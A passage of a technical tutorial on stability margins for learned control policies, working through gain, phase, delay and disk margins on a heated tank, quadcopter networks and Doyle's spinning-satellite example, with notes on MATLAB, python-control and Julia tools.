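An extra gain or delay at the actuator command represents errors between the policy's output and the process. For example, a heater might deliver 10 per cent more heat than commanded, or a network connection might delay the command. An extra gain or delay at a measurement represents a sensor that exaggerates deviations or reports them late. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) lists uncertainty in the process gain and in actuator efficiency among the things a gain factor may represent, and attributes delays to data transmission and the controller's computation time.

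The tank has one measurement and one command, so breaking the loop at either gives the same L and the same margins. With several signals, the margins generally depend on where the loop is broken. For example, suppose a 1 kg object slides without friction and a policy pushes it with a force of −x − v, where x is its position in metres and v is its velocity in metres per second. The loop stays stable until the extra delay reaches 0.71 seconds in the force command, 0.97 seconds in the velocity measurement alone, or 1.15 seconds in the position measurement alone. Delaying both measurements equally has the same effect as delaying the command, because the policy has no memory.

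The procedure that NASA teaches is to break one signal and leave all the others closed. For a break at command i, let b_i be column i of B and J_i row i of J. The process with the other loops closed then has the matrix A_i = A + BJC − b_i J_i C, and

L_i(s) = −J_i C (sI − A_i)⁻¹ b_i

Repeating this for each command and each measurement gives a complete set of single-signal margins. Engineers use disk margins for errors in several signals at once, which single-signal margins don't cover.

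### Reading the margins from the crossovers

One way to find the margins is to calculate L over a fine grid of frequencies and look for the points where |L| crosses 1 or its phase crosses −180°.

For the tank at 60 °C, |L| = 4/√(1 + 100ω²), which equals 1 at ω = 0.387 radians per minute. At that frequency the time constant contributes 75.5° of lag and the dead time 44.4°, a total of 119.9°. That leaves a phase margin of 60°, or 1.05 radians. Dividing this by 0.387 radians per minute gives a delay margin of 2.7 minutes.

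For the gain margin, the lag has to reach 180°, so

arctan(10ω) + 2ω = π

The solution is ω = 0.844 radians per minute, a period of about 7.4 minutes. At this frequency |L| is K/8.50, so the loop is stable if K is below 8.50. Neither the frequency nor the limit depends on the policy, so the gain margin at every operating point is 8.50/K.

| Operating point | Loop gain K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin |
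|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 4 | 2.13 | 60° | 2.7 min |
| 90 °C | 8 | 1.06 | 6° | 0.14 min |
| 120 °C | 0.08 | 106 | infinite | infinite |

(The unrounded slope at 60 °C, 2.04, would give a gain margin of 2.08.)

At 90 °C the loop is close to oscillating. If each kilowatt raised the temperature by 2.13 °C instead of 2 °C, or if the thermometer took 8 seconds longer to respond, a disturbance would no longer die out. The same policy has comfortable margins at 60 °C, so testing it only at that temperature would miss the problem.

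At 120 °C, |L| never reaches 1, so no delay can destabilize the loop. The margins are large because the policy hardly acts, so a large margin is not evidence of good control. The sensitivity function at zero frequency is 1/(1 + K), which is 0.93 at 120 °C, so the policy removes only about 7 per cent of a lasting disturbance, compared with 80 per cent at 60 °C and 89 per cent at 90 °C.

If L has several gain crossovers, the delay margin is the smallest of the delays computed at each one. Software can report a negative phase margin, meaning that the shorter route to −1 is a phase lead. Since a delay can only add lag, the engineer has to add 360° to a negative margin before converting it to a delay. In one of MathWorks' examples, the phase margins are −90° at 1 radian per second and 49° at 1.52 radians per second. The first corresponds to 270° of lag and a delay of 4.71 seconds, and the second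 to a delay of 0.56 seconds, so the delay margin is 0.56 seconds. A sharp resonance can produce a pair of crossovers between two neighbouring points of the frequency grid, so the grid should be finest around the process's resonances.

### Processes that are unstable without control

The example assumes that the tank's contents give off heat at a constant rate at 120 °C, but chemical reactions usually speed up as they get hotter. If the extra heat grew faster than the heat losses, the tank's temperature would keep rising by itself, and its model might become P(s) = 2e^(−2s)/(10s − 1), with the sign of the denominator's last term reversed.

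The loop is then stable only for K between 1 and 7.23. Below 1, the policy removes less heat than the reaction adds. With K = 4, the lower gain margin is 1/4 = 0.25, the upper one is 7.23/4 = 1.81, and the delay margin falls to 1.4 minutes. With K = 0.08, the loop is unstable, so it has no margins. The figures of 106 and infinity in the table therefore hold only for a stable process.

The lower limit in this example occurs at zero frequency, where L = −K, so a frequency grid that starts at 0.01 radians per minute would miss it. Tracking eigenvalues instead avoids this problem.

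### Bisecting on an inserted gain or delay

Seiler and colleagues point out that bisection can also find margins. The engineer inserts a factor g at the break, so the closed-loop matrix at command i becomes A_i + g b_i J_i C, with g = 1 for the original loop. The engineer increases g from 1, calculating the eigenvalues at each step, until one becomes unstable, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last stable value of g and the first unstable one. Decreasing g from 1 gives the lower margin in the same way.

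Bisection is particularly convenient for a policy that runs in discrete time, because a delay of whole samples then needs no approximation. Suppose the tank's controller reads the thermometer once a minute and holds the heating constant in between. In deviations from the operating point, the tank follows

y(k+1) = 0.905 y(k) + 0.190 u(k−2)

where the two minutes of dead time have become two stored commands. At 60 °C, the policy with the extra factor is u(k) = −2g y(k), and the eigenvalues z satisfy

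z³ − 0.905z² + 0.381g = 0

| Inserted gain g | Largest eigenvalue magnitude | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | yes |
| 2 | 1.05 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | yes |
| 1.75 | 1.01 | no |
| 1.625 | 0.99 | yes |

Further halving converges on a gain margin of 1.69, compared with 2.13 for a policy that acts continuously. At 90 °C the loop gain is twice as large, so the original loop has the same eigenvalues as g = 2 in the table and is unstable even with no added gain. Sampling once a minute is therefore too slow for this policy at 90 °C.

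To insert a delay of d whole samples, the engineer adds d more stored commands, which changes the equation to z^(2+d)(z − 0.905) + 0.381 = 0 at 60 °C. The loop is stable with two extra samples of delay and unstable with three. This agrees with the delay margin of 2.16 samples calculated from the crossover of the sampled loop. MathWorks' function returns the delay margin of a discrete-time loop in multiples of the sample time, which is easy to mistake for seconds. Many controllers calculate a command during one sample period and send it at the next, which already uses up one sample of the margin.

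Bisection assumes that the loop changes from stable to unstable only once within the interval. Mirkin's loop violates this assumption because it is stable at a delay of 5 but not at 1. A search that begins at a delay of 5 would miss the instability at 1, so the engineer should first scan upwards in small steps and bisect only within the first interval that ends in instability.

### Approximating a delay in continuous time

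In continuous time, a delay makes the closed loop's characteristic equation contain e^(−sτ), and, as Mirkin notes, such an equation has infinitely many roots. An ordinary eigenvalue routine cannot handle that. The common remedy is a Padé approximation, which replaces the delay with a ratio of two polynomials. The first-order version is

e^(−sτ) ≈ (1 − sτ/2)/(1 + sτ/2)

The first-order approximation of a delay has magnitude 1 at every frequency, as a true delay does, but its lag is too small at high frequencies, so it tends to overstate the margins. Frazzoli (2010), in *Recitation 11*, works through the loop k e^(−s)/(s + 1), which has the same form as the tank's. The true limit on the gain k is 2.26, but the approximation gives 3. He recommends the Nyquist plot for a reliable answer and the approximation only for rough estimates.

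The error is similar for the tank. A first-order approximation of its dead time puts the largest stable loop gain at 11 instead of 8.50, which overstates the gain margin at 90 °C as 1.38 instead of 1.06. A second-order approximation gives a largest stable gain of 8.58, within 1 per cent of the true value. One way to check the approximation is to raise its order until the margin stops changing. Frequency-response methods need no approximation, because the exact delay only adds a phase lag of ωτ to L.

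### Extra delay reduces the gain margin

The gain margin assumes that the delay in the model is correct, and the delay margin assumes that the gain is correct. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong. The engineer can put a plausible error of one kind into the loop and recalculate the margin for the other. For the tank at 60 °C, with a policy that acts continuously, the results are:

| Extra delay | Remaining gain margin |
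|---|---|
| none | 2.13 |
| 0.5 min | 1.73 |
| 1 min | 1.47 |
| 1.5 min | 1.29 |
| 2 min | 1.15 |
| 2.7 min | 1.00 |

One extra minute of dead time is within the delay margin of 2.7 minutes, but it reduces the permitted gain increase by more than half. A 50 per cent rise in gain reduces the delay margin to 0.94 minutes.

The row for half a minute also gives an estimate of the effect of sampling. If the controller updates the heating once a minute and holds it in between, the current command is on average half a minute old. Treating this as a half-minute delay gives a gain margin of 1.73, slightly above the exact 1.69. If the dead time were also a minute longer than expected, the total extra delay would be 1.5 minutes and the gain margin about 1.29.

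### How much delay the quadcopter networks tolerate

Izzo and colleagues calculated how much delay each of their 27 quadcopter networks could tolerate while hovering. They assumed that the network acts on the state from τ seconds earlier. Since these networks have no memory, this is equivalent to delaying the thrust and pitch-rate commands together by τ. The eigenvalues λ of the delayed loop then satisfy

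det(A_s + A_N e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

where A_s and A_N are, as before, the process's own slopes and the effect of the policy. The critical delay is the smallest τ at which one of the eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis.

This equation is nonlinear and has infinitely many solutions, so solving it numerically requires good starting guesses. Izzo and colleagues got these from a fifth-order Padé approximation applied separately to each of the five states. The approximation adds 25 internal states, so the guesses are the eigenvalues of an ordinary 30 × 30 matrix. They then solved the exact equation from those guesses, increasing τ until an eigenvalue crossed the imaginary axis.

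| Hidden layers | 50 neurons per layer | 100 neurons per layer | 200 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 ms | 140 ms | 134 ms |
| 2 | 34 ms | 29 ms | 26 ms |
| 3 | 23 ms | 22 ms | 24 ms |
| 4 | 26 ms | 32 ms | 50 ms |
| 5 | 37 ms | 37 ms | 60 ms |
| 6 | 39 ms | 91 ms | 43 ms |
| 7 | 56 ms | 71 ms | 50 ms |
| 8 | 69 ms | 59 ms | 42 ms |
| 9 | 91 ms | 47 ms | 24 ms |

Adding a second hidden layer helped the networks imitate the optimal control much better, but cut the delay they could tolerate by a factor of four to five. Izzo and colleagues describe this as a choice between optimality and robustness to delay. Among the 24 deeper networks, the critical delay varies by a factor of four, and half tolerate less than 40 milliseconds.

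The eigenvalues without delay would not have shown these differences. In three of the networks, the slowest motion decays to a tenth of its initial size in almost the same time, 1.39 or 1.40 seconds, but the critical delays are 24, 42 and 91 milliseconds.

Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) trained a later network for fast manoeuvres in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, and the same method gave it a critical delay of 63.8 milliseconds. They needed this figure because a real quadcopter takes time to estimate its state and change its rotor speeds. They also simulated a complete flight to a target with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds. At 36 milliseconds, little more than half the calculated margin, the quadcopter could neither follow the optimal trajectory nor hover at the end of it. Li and colleagues comment that the margin mostly describes stability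 at hover. It holds for small deviations from hover, but a fast manoeuvre takes the network through states where its slopes are different.

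## Calculating disk margins for one loop and for several

At 60 °C, the tank's loop tolerates a gain 2.13 times higher or 2.7 minutes of extra delay, but not both together. Finding which combinations it tolerates required recalculating the gain margin for each delay. A disk margin is a single number that covers a range of simultaneous gain and phase changes. Disk margins also apply to policies with several inputs and outputs, where small errors in two signals can destabilize a loop that tolerates a large error in either one alone.

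### The disk of gain and phase changes

Seiler and colleagues again insert a factor f, so that L becomes fL, but now f can be any complex number near 1. Its magnitude is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase. For example, f = 1.2e^(−0.1j) raises the gain by 20 per cent and adds 0.1 radians (5.7°) of lag. The allowed values of f form the set D(α, σ):

f = [1 + ½(1 − σ)δ] / [1 − ½(1 + σ)δ], for every complex number δ with |δ| < α

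When δ is zero, f is 1 and the loop is unchanged. As δ ranges over a disk of radius α around zero, f ranges over a disk that contains 1. The size α sets how much the gain and phase may change, and the skew σ sets whether the disk allows more increase or more decrease in gain. With σ = 0, the formula becomes f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), and the gain can rise or fall by the same factor.

At each frequency, the complex factor f stands for the combined effect of whatever the model leaves out, such as a slow valve or a sensor filter. No real component multiplies a signal by a fixed complex number at every frequency, so f may vary with frequency as long as it stays inside the disk.

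For a given skew, the disk margin α_max is the largest α for which the loop remains stable for every f in D(α, σ).

### Deriving the formula

As before, the loop reaches the edge of stability at a frequency ω when 1 + fL(jω) = 0. Substituting the expression for f and multiplying out gives

1 + L = δ[½(1 + σ) − ½(1 − σ)L]

The next step is to divide both sides by 1 + L. Since 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function S, and L/(1 + L) is 1 − S, the result is

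1 = δ[S + (σ − 1)/2]

At frequency ω, then, the smallest δ that can cause a steady oscillation has magnitude 1/|S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|. The loop is most vulnerable at the frequency where this is smallest, so

α_max = 1/‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ means the largest magnitude over all frequencies.

This result is exact. If |δ| is below α_max, no f in the disk puts a root of the closed loop's characteristic equation on the boundary between stable and unstable. The roots move continuously as f changes, so they all stay on the stable side if the unperturbed loop is stable, which the classical margins also require. At least one f on the edge of the disk does put a root on the boundary.

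With σ = 0, α_max is the smallest value of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L|, which is easy to compute from a table of L.

### Converting the margin to gain and phase ranges

Most engineers think in gains and degrees. The disk crosses the real axis at two points, which are the smallest and largest pure gain changes it contains:

γ_min = [2 − α(1 − σ)]/[2 + α(1 + σ)]
γ_max = [2 + α(1 − σ)]/[2 − α(1 + σ)]

The largest pure phase change φ satisfies

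cos φ = (1 + γ_min γ_max)/(γ_min + γ_max)

With σ = 0 these reduce to γ_max = (2 + α)/(2 − α), γ_min = 1/γ_max and φ = 2 arctan(α/2). For example, an α of 2/3 allows the gain to double or halve (±6 dB), or the phase to change by 37°. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a set of workshop slides, pairs those ranges with an α of 1/3, but its definition of α gives 2/3. Any comparison of a disk margin with a published requirement should therefore include the gain and phase ranges.

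The conversion applies while α is below 2/|1 + σ|, the value at which the disk becomes a half-plane. With σ = 0 this happens at α = 2, where the loop tolerates any positive gain combined with any phase change of less than 90°.

The third-order loop from earlier, L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), has an upper gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1°. Seiler gives its disk margin for σ = 0 as 0.458, and the loop is least robust at 1.955 radians per second. This disk margin guarantees that the loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor between 0.63 and 1.59, or if the phase changes by up to 25.8°.

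These ranges are narrower than the classical margins because the loop must also stay stable when gain and phase change together. The smallest destabilizing change on the disk's edge is f = 1.128 − 0.483j, which raises the gain by 23 per cent and adds 23.2° of lag. The classical gain margin, which assumes no added lag, would allow the gain to rise by 260 per cent.

The disk also shows how one kind of change uses up the allowance for the other. At a gain change γ, the largest safe phase change φ satisfies

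γ² − γ(γ_min + γ_max) cos φ + γ_min γ_max = 0

MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins* shows, in a plot of this curve for the same loop, that the loop can tolerate a gain change of about ±3 dB (a factor of 1.41) together with a phase change of about 17°, or ±4 dB with no phase change.

The phase lag from an extra delay grows with frequency, so at high enough frequencies the delay falls outside any disk of this kind that is smaller than a half-plane. The engineer should therefore still calculate the delay margin separately.

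### Skew

A different skew gives a different disk, which touches the limit of stability at a different point. MathWorks compares three skews for the same loop:

| Skew σ | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase change |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 to 1.37 | 29° |
| 0 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 26° |
| 2 | 0.77 to 1.72 | 21° |

All three rows are true of the loop, which is stable for any gain between 0.40 and 1.72 if the phase does not change. But quoting the best number from each row would be misleading, because the 29° in the first row comes from a disk that allows the gain to rise by less than 3 dB. MathWorks points out that with a gain increase of 4 dB, the safe phase change drops below 15°. It advises using σ = 0 unless there is a reason to expect mainly gain increases or mainly gain decreases.

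With σ = 1, α_max is 1/‖S‖∞, the shortest distance between the curve of L(jω) and −1. Some textbooks call this the modulus margin or vector gain margin. With σ = −1, f is 1 + δ, so δ is the relative error in the process model, and α_max is 1/‖T‖∞, where T = 1 − S is the complementary sensitivity function. For the loop above, α_max is 0.458 with σ = 0 but about 0.40 with σ = 1, so a report of a disk margin has to include the skew σ.

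### The excluded disk in the Nyquist plane

The condition 1 + fL ≠ 0 means that L ≠ −1/f. As f covers its disk, −1/f covers another disk, the excluded disk, which contains −1 and whose edge crosses the real axis at −1/γ_min and −1/γ_max. The curve of L(jω) cannot enter the excluded disk but touches its edge at the critical frequency. For the third-order loop with σ = 0, the edge crosses the real axis at −1.59 and −0.63.

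The classical gain margins depend only on where the Nyquist curve crosses the negative real axis, and the classical phase margin depends only on where it crosses the unit circle. Between those crossings, the curve can come close to −1 without affecting either margin.

Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example, a seventh-order loop with gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1 and a phase margin of 45°. It would meet a typical requirement of 6 dB and 45°, but its Nyquist curve passes very near −1. Calculating from the published coefficients gives an α_max of about 0.13, near 2.34 radians per second. This guarantees stability only for gains between 0.88 and 1.14, or phase changes of up to 7°. A gain increase of about 9 per cent combined with 5° of lag would make the loop oscillate.

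Seiler and colleagues explain that this was rarely a problem when engineers designed controllers graphically, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a curve. An optimizer that searches a rich class of controllers can improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop more sensitive to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

A trained network may be a controller of this kind, depending on its inputs and memory. The tank's policy isn't, because it has one input and no memory, so near an operating point it can only scale the process's frequency response. A recurrent policy, or one that receives a stack of past measurements, can reshape L in complicated ways. If its training or selection rewards large gain and phase margins, checking the disk margin is necessary.

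### Margin by frequency

The formula also gives a margin at each frequency:

α_max(ω) = 1/|S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|

The overall disk margin is the smallest value of α_max(ω) across all frequencies. A plot of α_max(ω) shows whether the margin is also small at other frequencies, which matters because models usually become less accurate as frequency rises. The sensitivity function S can be computed from the linear model or estimated by injecting test signals into the running loop.

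Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that has a resonance near 10 radians per second:

L(s) = 6.25(s + 3)(s + 5)/[s(s + 1)²(s² + 0.18s + 100)]

With σ = 0, the margin is about 0.7 near 0.8 radians per second, around the crossover. It rises at higher frequencies, then drops again to about 0.9 near the resonance. The overall margin reflects only the first dip. If the engineer knows the process well at 0.8 radians per second but knows the resonance only roughly, the second dip could be more dangerous.

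The engineer can also compare the margin with a specific error. Suppose the model omits the warm-up lag of the tank's heater, which has a time constant of half a minute. The missing factor is f = 1/(0.5s + 1), so the relative error has magnitude 0.5ω/√(1 + 0.25ω²). The natural skew for a relative error is −1, which makes the tolerance at each frequency 1/|T(jω)|. At 60 °C the tolerance is lowest near 0.62 radians per minute, where it is 0.83 and the error is 0.30. The error approaches 1 at high frequencies, but the loop's gain is so low there that the tolerance is far above 1. The error is below the tolerance at every frequency, so the heater's lag cannot destabilize the loop.

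### Disk margins of the heated tank

For the tank, L(s) = K e^(−2s)/(10s + 1), with K equal to 4, 8 and 0.08 at the three operating points. At 60 °C and 0.70 radians per minute, L is −0.538 − 0.174j. This gives |1 + L| = 0.493 and |1 − L| = 1.548, so 2|1 + L|/|1 − L| is 0.64. The value is slightly higher at neighbouring frequencies, so 0.64 is the disk margin. The same calculation at the other points gives:

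| Operating point | Disk margin (σ = 0) | Critical frequency (radians per minute) | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 1.94 | 35° |
| 90 °C | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 3° |
| 120 °C | 1.95 | 0.55 | 0.01 to 88 | 89° |

At 60 °C the guaranteed gain increase is close to the classical margin of 2.13, but the guaranteed phase change is much less than the classical 60°. The smallest destabilizing change raises the gain by 77 per cent and adds 18° of lag. At 0.70 radians per minute, that lag equals a delay of 0.45 minutes. This agrees with the earlier finding that an extra half-minute of delay leaves a gain margin of 1.73.

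At 90 °C, a gain error of about 5 per cent combined with just over 1° of lag is enough to make the loop oscillate. At 120 °C, the disk margin is close to its maximum of 2 because the policy barely acts.

Sampling once a minute reduces the disk margin at 60 °C from 0.64 to 0.46 and narrows the guaranteed gain range to 0.63–1.60. For the tank version that is unstable without control, the continuous loop with K = 4 has a disk margin of about 0.44.

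### Building the worst perturbation and replaying it

The calculation identifies a specific change that would destabilize the loop, and the engineer can test it in the full nonlinear simulator. The simulator works with real-valued signals, so the engineer has to replace the complex number f with a small dynamic system that has the same effect at the critical frequency. Seiler and colleagues describe how to construct this system.

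Let ω₀ be the critical frequency and δ₀ = 1/[S(jω₀) + (σ − 1)/2]. Write δ₀ as c e^(jθ) or −c e^(jθ), whichever allows c to be positive and θ to lie between 0 and 180°. Then set β = ω₀ tan(θ/2) and replace δ₀ by

δ(s) = ±c(s − β)/(s + β)

with the same sign. The fraction (s − β)/(s + β) has magnitude 1 at every frequency, and its phase falls from 180° to 0 as frequency rises. The choice of β makes the phase equal θ at ω₀. Substituting δ(s) into the formula for f gives a filter that stays on the edge of the disk at every frequency and equals the destabilizing f at ω₀. If δ₀ is a real number, a constant gain is enough.

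For the third-order loop, δ₀ is 0.212 − 0.406j, so c is 0.458, θ is 117.6° and β is 3.226. The filter is

f(s) = (0.627s + 3.226)/(s + 2.024)

Seiler and colleagues misprint the last constant as 2.2024. The filter multiplies slow signals by 1.59 and very fast ones by 0.63. MathWorks' *Disk Margin and Smallest Destabilizing Perturbation* inserts a filter with the same effect at the critical frequency into this loop and confirms that the closed loop then has a pair of undamped roots at 1.96 radians per second.

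For the tank at 60 °C, δ₀ is 0.567 − 0.290j and β is 2.904, which gives

f(s) = (0.517s + 2.904)/(s + 1.500)

with time in minutes. The filter belongs between the policy and the heater, but it should act only on the deviation from the resting command of 109.8 kW. Otherwise its slow gain of 1.94 would nearly double the resting heating and move the tank to a different operating point. In the simulator, the engineer subtracts 109.8 kW from the policy's command, filters the remainder and adds 109.8 kW back.

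After a small disturbance, the linear model predicts a temperature swing with a period of 2π/0.70, or about 9 minutes, that neither grows nor dies out. With the policy's unrounded slope of 2.04 instead of 2, the swing would grow slowly. If small swings in the simulator behave very differently, there is probably an error in the linearization, the sign of the feedback or the assumed delay. If they follow the prediction, the engineer can try larger disturbances to see whether the oscillation settles at a constant size or keeps growing, which the linear model cannot predict.

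Rerunning the simulation with 0.9δ(s) is a useful comparison. The perturbation is then strictly inside the disk, so a small disturbance should die out.

The formula covers linear changes to a linearized loop. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* extends the disk to nonlinear perturbations. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies nonlinear loops against input errors that include every constant gain between 1 − α and 1 + α.

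### Good margins in every loop, but not together

The disk margin formula also applies when the engineer breaks the loop at one command or measurement and leaves the other loops closed. This one-loop-at-a-time analysis assumes that every other signal is exactly as modelled.

MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* works through a well-known counterexample from Doyle. (MIMO means multiple-input, multiple-output.) A cylindrical satellite spins about its axis, and the controller has to regulate its rotation rates p and q about the two other axes, using torques u₁ and u₂. The spin couples the two rates:

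p′ = 10q + u₁
q′ = −10p + u₂

The controller receives the mixtures p + 10q and −10p + q and outputs their negatives as the two torques, so its Jacobian is −I. The coupling terms cancel, leaving p′ = −p and q′ = −q. Both rates decay independently with a time constant of 1 second.

Breaking the loop at either torque command or either measurement gives the loop transfer function 1/s. That loop has a phase margin of 90° and a disk margin of 2, and it stays stable at any positive gain. Judged by these margins, the satellite is about as robust as a feedback loop can be.

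Now suppose the first actuator delivers 0.9 times the commanded torque and the second delivers 1.1 times. The cancellation is no longer exact, and the rates follow

p′ = −0.9p + q
q′ = p − 1.1q

Each rate now feeds the other, and the combined effect is slightly stronger than the decay. One root of the characteristic equation is +0.005 per second, so a disturbance grows with a time constant of 200 seconds.

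The general case is short enough to do by hand. If the actuators multiply the torques by positive gains f₁ and f₂, the satellite is stable when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0

If either gain is 1, the second term vanishes and the other gain can take any positive value. One-loop-at-a-time analysis covers only those cases. If both gains are 10 per cent too high, the second term is positive and the loop is still stable. The loop can become unstable when one gain is too high and the other is too low. For gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the terms are 0.99 and −1.00, so their sum is negative.

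A policy trained in a simulator could learn a cancellation like this one. It works perfectly as long as the simulated actuators are perfect, so the reward does not penalize it.

### Multi-loop disk margins

The multi-loop disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every combination of factors f₁, f₂ and so on, where each channel has its own factor and the factors vary independently within the same disk D(α, σ). For the satellite with σ = 0, the margin at the two torque commands is 0.0997. This guarantees stability for gains between 0.905 and 1.105 in both channels, or phase changes of up to 5.7°.

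The engineer can apply the factors to all the commands, to all the measurements, or to both at once. The satellite's margin is the same for the commands and the measurements, but it falls to 0.0498 if all four signals can change, which allows a gain change of about 5 per cent in each. Errors in the commands and measurements multiply, so MathWorks recommends doubling the combined margin before comparing it with the other two.

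Margins calculated one loop at a time can't reliably rank controllers. On MathWorks' *diskmargin* page, the same satellite is also controlled with the gain matrix [1 −2; 0 1] instead of the identity. With the loops broken at the measurements, each loop on its own again has a disk margin of 2, but the multi-loop margin is 0.375. This controller tolerates gain errors of up to a factor of 1.46 in both channels, compared with 1.105 for the identity controller.

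Many learned policies send set-points to a conventional controller that runs faster, which creates two nested loops. NASA's slides compute the margins for such a pair, with an inner loop that has a bandwidth of 30 radians per second and two possible speeds for the outer loop:

| Where the perturbation acts | Outer loop at 5 radians per second | Outer loop at 15 radians per second |
|---|---|---|
| Inner process only | 1.23 | 0.80 |
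| Outer process only | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.37 |

The disk margin for changes in both processes allows 46° of phase change in each when the outer loop is at 5 radians per second, but only 21° when it is at 15. Both controllers in the example are conventional PIDs, but a policy that reacts almost as fast as the controller beneath it risks the same loss of margin.

Perturbations can also be placed inside the plant model, not only at the policy's inputs and outputs. Seiler and colleagues analyse a linearized aircraft model with a symmetric disk margin of 0.774 at the input to the airframe. Adding independent perturbations to the vertical force and the pitching moment, inside the aerodynamic model, reduces the margin to 0.428. This approach suits a policy trained on a simulator whose least reliable part is a known subsystem.

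### The structured singular value

For several loops, S becomes a matrix. At the policy's commands, it is S = (I + L)⁻¹, where L(s) = −JC(sI − A)⁻¹B in the earlier notation. At the measurements, L is −C(sI − A)⁻¹BJ, which is generally a different matrix. Let M = S + ½(σ − 1)I, and let Δ be the diagonal matrix with δ₁, δ₂ and so on along its diagonal. The condition for a steady oscillation becomes

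det(I − M(jω)Δ) = 0

With one loop, this is the equation 1 = δ[S + (σ − 1)/2] again. With several, the engineer needs the Δ that satisfies it with the smallest possible largest entry. The structured singular value, written μ(M), is one divided by the size of that entry, and the multi-loop disk margin is

α_max = 1/max μ(M(jω))

with the maximum over all frequencies.

The satellite is weakest for very slow signals. At zero frequency, with σ = 0, its matrix M has −0.5 in both diagonal positions and −10 and 10 in the other two. The condition is then

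(1 + δ₁/2)(1 + δ₂/2) + 100δ₁δ₂ = 0

If δ₂ is zero, δ₁ must be −2, so the one-loop disk margin is 2. If both can vary, the equation is satisfied by δ₁ = −0.0999 and δ₂ = 0.0999, which correspond to gains of 0.905 and 1.105. Analyzing one loop at a time misses the satellite's weakness because it uses only the diagonal entries of M, and the weakness is in the off-diagonal ones.

μ is usually difficult to compute exactly, so software computes lower and upper bounds. For the satellite, the resulting bounds on the disk margin are 0.0997 and 0.0999. If the bounds are far apart, the lower bound on the margin is the safe one to use. The margin tends to shrink as channels are added, because the perturbations have more ways to reinforce one another.

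### Software

In MATLAB, *diskmargin* takes the linearized loop in continuous or discrete time. It returns one-loop and multi-loop disk margins, their lower and upper bounds, the critical frequency, and the worst perturbation as a dynamic system. Like *allmargin*, it assumes negative feedback. If the unperturbed loop is unstable, it returns a disk margin of zero. The related function *wcdiskmargin* finds the smallest disk margin over a range of uncertain process models.

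python-control's *Version 0.10.2 Release Notes* announce a free alternative, the function *disk_margins*, in the main open-source control library for Python. According to the library's *control.disk_margins* page, the function handles one loop or several and accepts a skew, but it evaluates the margins only at frequencies the user supplies. Its documented outputs do not include a stability flag or the worst perturbation, so the engineer has to check stability separately and build the filter by hand.

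python-control's *Disk margin example* labels its gain margins in decibels, whereas MATLAB returns them as plain factors. The example's satellite case uses the [1 −2; 0 1] controller, so it should give 0.375, not 0.0997.

JuliaControl's RobustAndOptimalControl package for Julia has a *diskmargin* function. The package's reference page, *Exported functions and types*, follows the notation of Seiler and colleagues and lists the critical frequency and the destabilizing f among the results. For more general uses of the structured singular value, Adams, Dahdah and Forbes wrote dkpy, an open-source Python package built on python-control.

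As with the classical margins, a frequency grid can miss a narrow peak. MathWorks' *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* recommends a search without a grid, which MathWorks software offers for uncertain models. An engineer who uses a grid can refine it around each peak until α_max stops changing. The third-order loop is a convenient first test of any installation, because with σ = 0 it should give α_max = 0.4581 at 1.955 radians per second.

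## Injecting gain, delay and test signals into the nonlinear loop

The margins calculated so far apply to a linear approximation of the policy. An engineer can also run the policy itself in a nonlinear simulator, insert extra gain or delay at the break, and increase it until the loop oscillates. This needs no Jacobian and accounts for whatever the simulator models, such as clipping, filters and sampling. Alternatively, the engineer can add a small known signal at the break while the loop runs and calculate L from the response. This doesn't require bringing the loop close to instability, so engineers can use it on real equipment.

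### Inserting the gain or delay

In the tank example, the extra block goes between the policy and the heater. Like the filter that reproduces the worst disk perturbation, a gain block should multiply only the deviation from the resting command. If a factor of 2 multiplied the whole command at 60 °C, the resting temperature would move to about 87 °C and the loop would oscillate there. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the gain margin at 60 °C is below 2, when it is 2.08.

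A delay does not move the operating point, but the delay block needs initial values for the past commands, and these should all equal the command at the operating point. If they were zero, a 2.7-minute delay would switch the heater off for 2.7 minutes and cool the tank by about 50 °C.

Some policies receive their own previous action as an input. That input should be taken from before the inserted block, because a real policy would receive no information that the actuator had altered its command. Clements, in *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment*, made a similar choice in a simulation of NASA's Space Launch System rocket, which has a conventional controller. Part of that controller uses the actuator command in a separate calculation. Clements changed the gain and delay after the point where that calculation takes the command, so that the change acted on the whole loop.

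### Deciding whether a run is stable

The run should begin at the operating point with a short disturbance, because a lasting change in the heat load would move the operating point. In the tank, an extra 5 kW of heating for one minute raises the temperature by about 1 °C. If halving the disturbance changes the measured margin, the disturbance is too large for a comparison with the linear result.

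Before the first run, the engineer also needs to choose a rule for calling a run stable or unstable. For example, the loop could count as stable if the swings shrink tenfold and unstable if they grow tenfold. Close to the limit, either change takes a long time, so the length of the run limits how precisely the engineer can locate the margin. For the tank at 60 °C, the linear model gives a growth rate of about 0.36ε per minute, where ε is the fraction by which the gain exceeds its limit. With the gain 5 per cent too high, the swings take about 130 minutes, or 17 oscillations, to grow tenfold. With the gain 1 per cent too high, they take nearly 11 hours.

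Delay trials on the tank need even longer runs because the oscillation is slower. With a delay half a minute beyond the limit, the oscillation takes nearly three hours to grow tenfold. Clements found that instability from added delay took at least 10 to 20 seconds, or two to four oscillations, to appear in the rocket, whose crossover frequency is about 0.2 hertz.

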